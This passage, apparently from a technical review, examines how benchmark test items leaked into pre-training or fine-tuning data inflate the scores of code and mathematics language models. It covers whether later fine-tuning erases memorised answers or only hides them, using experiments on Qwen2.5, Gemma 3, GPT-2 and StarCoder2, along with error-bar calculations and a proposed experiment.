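Recall also depends on temperature, the setting for randomness. At 0, the model always writes its most probable token. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 eliminated about 45% of the largest MATH model's accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA and StarCoder at a temperature of 0.1 on functions that mostly averaged under 100 tokens. The low temperature and short functions both favor recall. Benchmarks that require whole classes or programs should be harder to recite.

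The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies are specific to MATH and its scoring. A partly memorized solution usually ends in a wrong answer and scores zero, but a partly memorized C# method can gain many points of BLEU. That may be why 20 exposures were enough to give the untuned GPT-2 a clear lead on code translation. Scoring code by tests passed is closer to MATH scoring because the program has to work, though any working program counts.

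The MATH models' total collapse on reworded problems may not carry over to code models either. The MATH models could solve almost nothing without recall, whereas a capable code model can write much of a function unaided and may need memory only for an unusual call or a special case. Code models may therefore keep part of an unfair advantage on altered test items, as Qwen did on the renamed TLA+ tasks. So a small drop after rewording is weaker evidence that a score is uncontaminated than the MATH results would suggest.

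## Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In GPT-2, the contamination gap shrank as fine-tuning went on. But Kocyigit and Yildirim report that in larger models, a gap that had almost vanished during pre-training came back after fine-tuning on clean data. If they are right, a pre-trained model that looks unaffected by contamination can still give inflated scores later. But they appear to have trained each model only once, and many of the gaps they report are within the margin of error, especially in code.

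### Five copies, then 23 billion tokens of other text

The researchers started from four public decoders: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pre-training on 25 billion tokens, of which 14.9 billion came from web pages, 6.5 billion were mathematics and 3.6 billion were code. An earlier attempt with web text alone had made the models much worse at mathematics and code.

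The contaminated models' training data included five copies each of two test sets, scattered through the first 2 billion tokens. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 school mathematics word problems, and the MBPP test set has 500 short Python programming tasks. The next 23 billion tokens contained no test items.

The contaminated and clean models then received the same post-training on the benchmarks' separate training questions. One set of runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a worked solution, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own attempts. Both methods used about the same number of updates.

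The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct answer gets an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time.

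On math problems, a correct answer earned 2 points, and following the required format earned smaller rewards. On coding problems, the reward was mainly the share of unit tests passed.

### The gap on GSM8K at each stage

The contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B improved sharply on GSM8K when it was trained on the test set, then fell back to the clean model's level as pre-training continued. After 25 billion tokens, the four models showed no consistent gap.

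Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found a similar spike and decline. They inserted 7,814 documents into the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and compared it with a twin trained on otherwise identical data. The model assigned each document a higher probability right after the document appeared in training. For documents inserted in the first sixth of those 50 billion tokens, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end.

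Post-training brought the GSM8K gap back. It was above 2 points in all four models after GRPO, and in all but the smallest after supervised fine-tuning. The largest gap, 4 points, was in Qwen2.5-0.5B after GRPO. In the other three models, the gap was larger after supervised fine-tuning than after GRPO.

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that continued pre-training had hidden the test items without erasing them, and that post-training made them usable again. The injected questions may instead have left the model better prepared to learn from similar training questions, even if it no longer remembered any answers. Results for individual questions would help to decide between these explanations, but the study gives only total scores. If the contaminated model had recovered memorized answers, its extra correct answers should mostly be to questions it had also got right during the spike.

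### The gap on MBPP

The code results followed the same pattern, but the spike was much higher on MBPP than on GSM8K. The researchers take this as a sign that models memorise code more readily on first exposure. The spike then faded, and after either kind of post-training the gap was again above 2 points.

The evidence for code is weaker than for mathematics. Kocyigit and Yildirim show MBPP results only for the larger models, because the smaller models' scores were too noisy. MBPP's test set is also smaller, so a gap of 2 to 4 points means 10 to 20 problems, compared with 26 to 53 on GSM8K.

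### Gains on GSMPlus and HumanEval

The researchers also tested the models on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which they had not injected into the training data, to tell inflated scores from general improvement. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap grew only on the contaminated benchmarks, which suggests inflation. After GRPO, it also grew on the uncontaminated ones, though by less, and the researchers conclude that the models had gained some general skill from the leaked items during GRPO.

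GSMPlus is a poor stand-in for unseen questions because it consists of altered GSM8K test questions, with eight variants of each (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *GSM-Plus*). In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest at $2 each, so the answer is 18. One variant changes the numbers, which makes the answer 27. Another only rewords the question, and a third adds irrelevant details, so the answer to both is still 18.

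A model that had memorised the answer 18 could therefore get two of the eight variants right without calculation. If memory alone produced a 4-point gap on GSM8K and carried over fully to those two variants, it would produce a 1-point gap on GSMPlus, so a small gain on GSMPlus is not good evidence of general skill.

The prompt format may also explain GRPO's apparent generalisation. The researchers injected the test items in exactly the form they later used for evaluation, with "Let's think step by step" after each question. Supervised fine-tuning used the same format, so both models learned it. GRPO used a different one, with a system message, special tags and a worked example. After GRPO, only the contaminated model had been trained on the evaluation format during the experiment, which could help it on any benchmark tested that way.

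Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the prompt contributed to the contaminated models' lead after post-training. Familiarity with the prompt cannot fully explain that lead, because these models had the same advantage before post-training and were not clearly ahead then. Adding ordinary questions in the same format to the clean corpus would remove the difference in familiarity.

HumanEval is a separate benchmark, so as a check on MBPP it may miss gains that are real but specific to MBPP's style. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded equivalents of half of the MBPP problems, and its score on the other half rose by 7 points. A gap on MBPP but not on HumanEval could therefore come partly from practice with MBPP-like tasks. Injecting half of the MBPP test set and keeping the other half unseen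 would separate this practice effect from gains limited to the injected problems.

### Larger models and the difference between the gaps

To measure how inflation changes with model size, Kocyigit and Yildirim subtract one gap from the other:

$$D = G(\text{GSM8K}) - G(\text{GSMPlus})$$

This is inflation, with GSMPlus as the unseen items.

$D$ was higher in the larger models both before post-training and after supervised fine-tuning. After GRPO, it was lower in the larger models, and in some cases negative. The researchers conclude that larger models exploit memorised items more after supervised fine-tuning, but generalise from them after GRPO.

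Four models are too few to establish this. They include only two sizes from each family, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and 1 and 4 billion for Gemma 3. The negative values are also odd. General skill should help on both leaked questions and altered versions, but memory should help less on the altered ones, so the lead on GSM8K should be at least as large as the lead on the altered versions. The negative values could be due to chance, or to GSM8K being easier and leaving less room for improvement. An earlier abstract by Kocyigit and Yildirim, for a 2025 workshop, presents the other findings but not the one about model size.

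### The margin of error

Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate a 95% interval for each gap from the two models' scores $p$ and the number of test items $n$:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{SE_{\text{contaminated}}^2 + SE_{\text{clean}}^2}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval is widest when both models score 50%. For that case on GSM8K, each standard error is 1.38 points and the interval is ±3.8. The table applies the formula to three of the benchmarks, and its last column shows what pairing the items would probably do:

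| Benchmark | Items | Scores of 20% or 80% | Scores of 50% | Scores of 50%, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | ±3.1 | ±3.8 | ±2.7 |
| MBPP | 500 | ±5.0 | ±6.2 | ±4.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±8.7 | ±10.8 | ±7.7 |

On GSM8K, a 4-point gap is barely significant, and a 2-point gap is not. On MBPP, gaps of 2 to 4 points are not significant at any of these scores. HumanEval has so few problems that a gap as large as the one on MBPP could go undetected, so the lack of a visible gain there is weak evidence about whether the MBPP gap is inflation.

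It is harder to show that the gap came back than that a gap exists, because this requires comparing two gaps, which involves four scores, each with its own error. If all four scores are near 50%, the interval for the change in the gap is ±5.4 points on GSM8K and ±8.8 on MBPP, so a rise from 0 to 4 points would not be significant on either benchmark. The interval for $D$ is also at least ±4 points at such scores.

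The four GSM8K results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. Every gap after GRPO is above 2 points, so the average is too, and averaging over four pairs of models roughly halves the interval to ±1.9. MBPP has too few results for averaging to help as much.

### What pairing the items would change

The formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the error from the difference on each question. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and $G$ is the gap, then

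$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - G^2}{n}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this paired error is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. This makes the interval about 30% narrower, as in the last column of the table. Models that share a starting checkpoint may agree more often than most pairs, which would narrow the interval further.

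Suppose the contaminated model solves 58 MBPP problems that the clean model misses, and the clean model solves 43 that the contaminated model misses. The gap is 3 points with a paired interval of ±3.9, so it could still be chance. On GSM8K, the same proportions would be 153 and 113 questions, and the interval would be ±2.4, making the 3-point gap significant. A paired comparison could therefore confirm some of the GSM8K gaps, but probably not those on MBPP. It requires only the models' answers to each question and no new training.

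GSMPlus needs a further correction because its 10,552 questions come in groups of eight variants, and a model that fails one variant is more likely to fail the others. Treating all the questions as independent gives an interval of ±1.3 points at scores of 50%. If a model always got all eight variants in a group right or all eight wrong, the interval would be ±3.8 points, the same as for GSM8K. The true interval lies between these two values.

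### One training run per condition

Kocyigit and Yildirim acknowledge that none of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pre-trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.75 on HumanEval, so two such models could easily differ by 1.4 and 4.9 points, respectively, by chance. These figures are a rough guide because the models averaged only 4% on GSM8K and 12% on HumanEval.

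The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 runs should vary less in pre-training, because each pair started from the same trained weights, but post-training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek reasoning tasks after fine-tuning the same 35-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. In the weakest run, the model often left out the required answer line. A similarly weak run in one clean model could create a gap much larger than 4 points, though this would be unlikely to happen to the clean model in every pair.

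*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a better design, using the small model Pythia-160M. Each training seed has a matching clean run. The contaminated model is trained on 200 of the 400 test items, leaving 200 unseen items from the same benchmark. Adding clean post-training to this design would directly test whether the gap returns.

### Earlier exposure to the tests

The four starting checkpoints may have been less clean than the experiment assumes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included public mathematics tests. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The model completed 4.4% of the problems word for word. None of the seven models in that study could do this for recent competition problems.

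Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contained an equivalent of every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP, often worded quite differently. Standard filters remove almost none of these equivalents. Outright copies also occur. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that four recent base models, none of them Qwen or Gemma, reproduced 0.8% to 80% of the GSM8K test set with its answers, and 0% to 9% of MBPP.

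Earlier exposure to the tests would likely shrink the gap between the contaminated and clean models, since the clean model might also reproduce some memorized answers. The reported gaps could then understate the effect of five copies on a model that had never been trained on the tests. Earlier exposure would not create a gap by itself, because both models started from the same checkpoint.

### Evidence from other models in 2026

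No published study appears to have repeated Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, which added test items to models that had already been trained. Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning weakened memorised MATH solutions, point out that they instead spread the test items through pre-training from scratch. In their experiment, fine-tuning raised the loss on the test set only above 10 copies. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models saw five, so the two results are compatible.

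Banaei and colleagues come closest to testing whether post-training strengthens old traces. They put OLMo 2 and its twin through the full public post-training recipe and measured how much more probability the exposed model still assigned to the inserted documents than the other model did. After supervised fine-tuning, 70% of the original difference remained. This rose to 90% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and was 89% after reinforcement learning. The difference never exceeded its level before post-training.

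This is consistent with the return of the gap on GSM8K. Most of the inserted documents were research papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, and post-training included no tasks that depended on them. Banaei and colleagues also measured probabilities, not test scores. Even if the trace of contamination stays the same, it could affect scores more once fine-tuning has taught the model to answer in the right form.

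### Why small code models might not show this

Yang and colleagues found no significant gap in RoBERTa and GPT-2 after full fine-tuning. One likely reason is that they fine-tuned much more heavily. They used 26 fine-tuning examples for every exposure to a contaminated CodeTrans item. In the GSM8K experiment, GRPO's single pass over the training set covered about 7,500 questions, close to one for each of the roughly 6,600 exposures from the five copies. GPT-2 also kept its lead while it was only lightly fine-tuned.

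Light fine-tuning can explain why a gap survives, but not why it grows. The shared prompt is a more likely reason for the growth. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K used exactly the same format of question, prompt and solution in which the model had seen the test items. If billions of tokens of other text had made that format less familiar, training on it again could have helped the model retrieve the stored answers. GRPO used a different prompt, which fits its smaller gaps in three of the four models, but a gap also returned after GRPO.

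The small code models had no comparable delay between exposure and fine-tuning, because the test items were mixed throughout the pre-training corpus and appeared again on every pass. Fine-tuning therefore had no hidden performance gap to bring back. RoBERTa also had a new decoder, so fine-tuning could not simply restore an earlier way of producing answers.

Capacity may matter as well. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models are about 3 to 30 times as large as the small code models and had already been trained on far more text. They can store more and solve many of the problems on their own, so even weak memorization of one step may be enough to correct a wrong answer.

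The code results may also need no explanation, since the MBPP gaps are compatible with zero and the small-model results on generating code from English are compatible with inflation of a few points. A team could distinguish between the explanations by injecting MBPP items early in the pre-training of one larger model, then varying the prompt and the number of fine-tuning passes, with several seeds for each setting.

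## Why fine-tuning weakens the effect, and whether the memory is erased

After heavy fine-tuning, the contaminated GPT-2 scored no better than the clean one. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the advantage from contamination faded but then seemed to return. Both results could be right if a model can keep a memorised item without using it. This matters to anyone who trains a model further, because memorised answers can come back unless they have been erased.

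### Four explanations and what they predict

A memorised test item, such as the Persian constructor with its C# translation, could stop raising the score for four reasons:

- Overwriting: new updates change the parameters that held the C# version, and the model can no longer produce it.
- Hiding: the parameters still hold the C# version, but the Java method in its new task format no longer triggers it.
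- Catching up: the contaminated model can still recite the C# version, but the clean model has learned to translate the method just as well.
- Never stored: pre-training did not link the two versions in a form that the model could use to write a translation.

| Explanation | Contamination gap | Recall of the exact text | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Closes as the contaminated model loses answers | Falls, whatever the prompt | Practice on other memorised items does not restore it |
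| Hiding | Closes as the contaminated model stops using answers | Falls in the task format but may survive in the original one | A little practice on other memorised items restores it |
| Catching up | Closes as the clean model improves | Stays high | The gap stays closed on this task |
| Never stored | Absent even before fine-tuning | Absent throughout | No gap appears |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The contaminated GPT-2 scored higher than the uncontaminated one before fine-tuning, so it had stored something usable. RoBERTa may never have done so.

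The clean model's catching up during fine-tuning explains GPT-2's result only if the contaminated model's early lead came mainly from general familiarity with C#. If the contaminated model had still reproduced memorized references, it would have stayed ahead. The fine-tuned clean model scored about 31 on Java to C#, so reproducing ten of the 1,000 references would have created a gap of about 0.7 points. The actual gap was 0.06. Either the contaminated model could never reproduce many references, or it had lost them or stopped using them by the end of fine-tuning.

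### Forgetting during long pre-training

Ordinary pre-training can also make a model forget test items. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted multiple-choice questions with their correct answers into the pre-training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The questions came from seven benchmarks, and each appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. The researchers held out another 10,000 questions for comparison.

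A "Chinchilla" is a unit of training length equal to about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the developers of the model it is named after. After one Chinchilla, a model with 124 million parameters correctly answered 96% of the questions that had appeared 144 times in its training data and 42% of those that had not.

To measure forgetting, the researchers put all the copies into the second Chinchilla of a longer run and then continued with clean text. After one Chinchilla of clean text, the model still did better on seen questions than on unseen ones at every level of repetition. After five, it did equally well on both, even for questions with 144 copies. The model must have lost the answers or stopped using them, because more web text would not raise a model this small from 42% to anywhere near 96% on unseen questions.

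When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, forgetting levelled off and left a lasting difference in loss between seen and unseen questions. Fine-tuning usually repeats its data too, and Yang and colleagues made 50 passes over the same examples. If the result carries over to fine-tuning, some trace of the test items should remain even after the score gap has closed.

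Larger models took longer to forget benchmark questions they were trained on. Including four copies of each question in the training data raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B, an open model, by an average of 17 points across four benchmarks. Another 25,000 updates on ordinary data removed 87% of that gain. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1-billion-parameter version and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount. Fine-tuning long enough to remove the gain in a small code model may therefore be too short for a large one.

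Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test on an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, as one of ten experiments in a single training run. The run used seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the copies were spread evenly through it. The model scored about 1 point higher on questions with 4 copies than on unseen ones, and 19 points higher on questions with 144 copies.

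Other questions appeared only during the second Chinchilla, and most of their effect faded. But after five more Chinchillas, the effect was still significant for 144 copies and for 4 copies, though not for the levels in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the odd result at 4 copies reflects differences between the groups of questions. Such differences could also explain the result at 144 copies, so the replication confirms that forgetting is strong but not that it becomes complete.

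Neither study tested whether the answers were erased. Both measured accuracy and loss during continued pre-training. The gap returned in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, so the effect's disappearance may not mean the memory is gone.

### How much weight decay can explain

One cause of forgetting can be calculated. Many training methods shrink every parameter slightly at each update, which is called weight decay. Bordt and colleagues show how much of an old update is still present in the parameters after $n$ more updates. The remaining share is

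$$s_n = (1-\lambda\gamma_1)(1-\lambda\gamma_2)\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_n) \approx e^{-\lambda(\gamma_1+\gamma_2+\dots+\gamma_n)}$$

where $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_n$ are the learning rates of the later updates and $\lambda$ is the weight decay setting. A higher value of either makes old updates fade faster. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible settings, with $\lambda = 0.1$ throughout:

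| Kind of training | Learning rate | Updates | Share of the old update left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.0003 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Pre-training | 0.0003 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 160 | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 16,000 | 92% |

In the graded GPT-2 test on 500 examples, the lead on Java to C# was no longer significant after about 160 fine-tuning updates. The full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on CodeTrans took about 16,000. At these settings, weight decay would have removed less than a tenth of the pre-training updates even in the longer run, so it cannot explain why the gap closed, and the cause must be the fine-tuning updates themselves.

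In the pre-training study, the measured effect of contamination also fell faster than the formula for $s_n$ predicts. This held at all four weight decay settings that Bordt and colleagues used when they continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model. Stronger decay made the model forget sooner, but it also forgot without any weight decay. The formula therefore gives a rough upper limit on how long an effect lasts. By that estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training.

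### What StarCoder2 reproduced before and after fine-tuning

Fabio Salerno and two colleagues tested recall of the text directly in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*. They took 1,000 Java passages from StarCoder2's pre-training data, each 300 tokens long and with more than three duplicates in that data. They gave the model the text leading up to the last 50 tokens and counted how often it reproduced those 50 exactly. They then fine-tuned the three sizes of StarCoder2 to complete lines of Java, with three passes over 20,000 files that did not contain the test passages, and repeated the measurement.

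| Model | Context given | Before | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 tokens | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| 7B | 100 tokens | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| 15B | 100 tokens | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| 3B | 250 tokens | 48.3% | | | 15.0% |
| 7B | 250 tokens | 49.8% | | | 17.8% |
| 15B | 250 tokens | 54.9% | | | 23.5% |

The study's summary describes the 54.9% as a share of "extractable" data, but it is a share of all 1,000 passages. The study also reports that the 15B model lost 30% of the passages it could reproduce, but 30 is the drop in percentage points, from 45.5% to 15.5%. The model lost about two thirds of those passages.

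These results suggest that catching up is not the whole explanation, because recall of the text fell sharply and no clean model was involved. They fit both overwriting and hiding, but the timing favours hiding. Nearly all the loss of recall came in the first pass, whereas steady overwriting should have continued in the second. The learning rate fell during training, but if it fell evenly to zero, the second pass still accounted for a third of the learning rate summed over training.

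The 7B model also probably kept some of the test passages all along, since it recovered from 1.5% to 11.0% in the second pass without seeing them again. But this evidence comes from a single training run of a model that its own developers found weak for its size. Some of the recovered passages may also be standard Java that any model could complete after more practice.

Predictable text affects the other figures too. Before fine-tuning, the 15B model reproduced 30% of a set of repeated passages from the fine-tuning files, even though the researchers had chosen files that should not have been in its pre-training data. Licence notices probably account for many of these passages, because they made up 107 of the 120 such passages that the 3B model reproduced from a similar set. The 54.9% figure therefore overstates how much the model had memorised from those files.

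The losses also varied by type of text. In the 15B model, with 100 tokens of context:

| Type of text | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 35% | 16% | 46% |
| Lists and other stored data | 81% | 29% | 35% |
| Documentation | 30% | 9% | 31% |
| Licence notices | 76% | 12% | 16% |

Recall of memorised licences may have fallen most because the fine-tuning files contained competing ones. Those files came from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require modified versions to stay open, and StarCoder2's pre-training data excluded such projects. After fine-tuning, the model may complete a file's opening comment with a different licence. If so, the model is most likely to stop reproducing the memorised answer to a contaminated test item when the fine-tuning examples resemble that item but have different answers.

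Recalling pre-training text does not necessarily raise a model's test score, but a good deal of that text was still retrievable after three passes of fine-tuning, especially from the largest model.

### Forgetting that further training can undo

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting, but some of this loss is only apparent. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a model that had finished new training answered about 20% of its old questions about invented people correctly. After brief retraining on half of those questions, it answered 96% of the other half correctly, so the facts had survived the new training.

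The conditions made it easier for their model to keep its memory. The fine-tuning used a very low learning rate of 0.000005, and the answers were short facts such as a birthday. A 60-token function is easier to damage because one wrong token can break it. The result shows that a large drop in score can come almost entirely from memory being hidden rather than erased, but not that it usually does.

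Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, report something similar for skills. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over an existing ability, and the ability came back after a few updates on a task that needed it. But a memorized test item is probably easier to erase than a skill, because the model may have seen the item only 20 times, while it learned the skill from many training examples.

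In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how the same training run can make a model's stored facts harder to recall and also erase them. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, with each group's answers, such as home towns and employers, drawn from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people with answers from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The first group never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from facts that the model still stored.

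In a simplified version of the model, each question becomes a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the part that all questions share, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. Because of the shared part, an update for a new fact also moves the model's internal representations of the old ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,000 new facts, whatever the corrections have in common acts on every fact with a weight of 0.5. The correction specific to one new fact has a weight of only 0.001.

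Early training therefore moves all the representations together, towards answers from the second list. The first group's facts keep their positions relative to each other, but those answers now outscore the correct ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes the new facts harder to tell apart, so training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up, causing the slow decline.

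When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, then removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, but removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

It is unclear which process dominates for contaminated code. In Java-to-C# translation, the fine-tuning answers and the memorised answers are both in C#, so the test items resemble the second group of people, whose answers came from the favoured list. The common shift had little effect on facts about that group, which were lost mainly through the slow changes that amount to overwriting.

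But GPT-2's lead faded within about 160 updates, which seems fast for gradual damage. Hidden facts also need not come back by themselves. In OLMo 2, old facts recovered when the new answers were arbitrary, but not when the question gave a clue to the answer, as the name of a car model does to its maker. A Java method gives many clues to its C# version, so a hidden translation might stay hidden however long the fine-tuning lasts.

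Schaeffer and colleagues provide better evidence for overwriting. They used the same MATH format in pre-training and fine-tuning, and fine-tuning still raised the loss on heavily repeated test solutions. A new prompt format cannot have hidden those solutions, though a more general shift in the model's outputs could have. Kocyigit and Yildirim also kept the format unchanged in supervised fine-tuning, but in their experiments the gap returned, perhaps because the format had become unfamiliar to the model by then.

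### Why LoRA may preserve more

If full fine-tuning closes the gap by overwriting, a method that changes the model less should leave more of the gap. Hernández López and colleagues found this with LoRA on some tasks, and freezing layers had a similar effect in code search. But LoRA often learns the new task less well, so the gap might also have remained because the clean model caught up less.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both perform equally well on the new task. This supports overwriting or hiding as the explanation more than catching up. However, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning with some learning rates and LoRA scaling factors.

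The benefit also depends on the subject and on LoRA's rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, models trained on programming instructions scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA with a rank of 64. Models trained on mathematics scored nearly the same with both methods, at 0.559 after full fine-tuning and 0.567 after LoRA with a rank of 256. These tests measure broad abilities rather than single items.

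Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%. Since the model trained without freezing had kept most of the facts, freezing probably worked by keeping them accessible. Freezing may therefore have widened the gaps that Hernández López and colleagues found both by keeping the memory accessible and by reducing overwriting.

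Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing pre-training data into the new training, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found very effective. But if that data contains test items, it would presumably refresh the model's memory of those too. The same study notes that low learning rates also reduce forgetting but require many more updates.

### An experiment to separate erasing from hiding

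No published experiment on code models has tested whether answers that seem forgotten can be recovered. A suitable one would adapt the recovery test by Zheng and colleagues. It needs a decoder small enough to pre-train several times and a set of programming problems with unit tests, split at random into three groups of 500:

- Probe problems, which occur with their solutions in the contaminated model's pre-training data
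- Reminder problems, which occur there in the same way
- Unseen problems, which neither model meets before the final test

The clean model's pre-training data contains none of the three. Both models go through the same fine-tuning on other problems until the contamination gap on the probe problems has closed. The researchers then train a copy of each model briefly on the reminder problems and test it on the probe problems. They count the reference solutions that each model reproduces exactly. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

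| Probe solutions reproduced, out of 500 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Contaminated, if overwritten | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Contaminated, if hidden | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Contaminated, if the clean model caught up | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If pre-training never stored the solutions, the contaminated model should match the clean one throughout. The last row requires unit tests because the two models solve equally many problems there, but only the contaminated one reproduces the reference solutions. Testing on unseen problems shows whether the reminder made the contaminated model better at programming in general.

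If the reminder brought the solutions back, that would show they had been hidden. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence of erasure, because the reminder may have been too short or in the wrong format. The researchers should therefore also try it earlier in fine-tuning, when the contaminated model has only just begun to lose its lead. If the reminder restores solutions after 5 passes but not after 50, erasure is the more likely explanation for the later loss.

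A second check, which needs no further training, is to remove the strongest direction from each weight change, as Palit and colleagues did. Running the whole comparison with both full fine-tuning and LoRA would show whether LoRA keeps more of the solutions or only makes them easier to retrieve.

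## Test data in the fine-tuning set

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers put test items in the pre-training data and then fine-tuned the model on other examples. Test items can also end up in the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues advise paying more attention to that case when a model is fine-tuned. They infer this from their null result, which suggests that contamination in pre-training does little harm after heavy fine-tuning. But they never put test items in a fine-tuning set, so their result doesn't show how much harm that does.

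Other researchers have measured that harm and found it very large for small models fine-tuned over many passes. The advice is harder to confirm for large models fine-tuned briefly on a large dataset.

### Why a leak into fine-tuning should matter more

Suppose the Persian constructor and its C# translation are in the fine-tuning set. The Java version is the input and the C# version is the target, exactly as in the test, and RoBERTa's new decoder also trains on the pair. RoBERTa predicts a given token of the C# version about three times in pre-training, but 50 times in 50 passes of fine-tuning.

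A fine-tuning set is also much smaller than a pre-training corpus, so the item makes up a larger share of the data. The table shows how many updates include a given item. The first three rows use the settings of Yang and colleagues, assuming batches of 32 throughout, and the last two use invented but plausible settings for a larger model.

| Training run | Updates | Updates with the item | Share |
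|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 160,000 Java functions, 20 passes | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,300 CodeTrans pairs, 50 passes | 16,100 | 50 | 0.31% |
| Fine-tuning on 500 pairs, 5 passes | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |
| Pre-training on a trillion tokens, one copy, one pass | 250,000 | 1 | 0.0004% |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, 3 passes | 2,350 | 3 | 0.13% |

On CodeTrans, the test item's share of the data is about 15 times as high in fine-tuning as in pre-training. For the larger model it is about 300 times as high, which still understates the difference. A 200-token function is 1/20,000 of a pre-training batch of 4 million tokens, but 1/128 of a fine-tuning batch of 128 examples.

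A test item in the fine-tuning set also appears closer to the end of training. It comes up in every pass, so on average only about 160 updates follow its last appearance, compared with all 16,100 fine-tuning updates for an item that appeared only in pre-training.

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, the study of translation between human languages, gives some support to the point about timing. When the test sentences appeared later in pre-training, the models' scores rose less at first but kept a larger advantage at the end. Spreading the sentences evenly through pre-training inflated the final scores more than concentrating them at any one point, even late in training. Fine-tuning on a leaked item over many passes combines both conditions, since the model sees the item throughout fine-tuning, including at the end. According to the study, experiments that add test items during fine-tuning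 or extended pre-training exaggerate the effect of contamination in ordinary pre-training.

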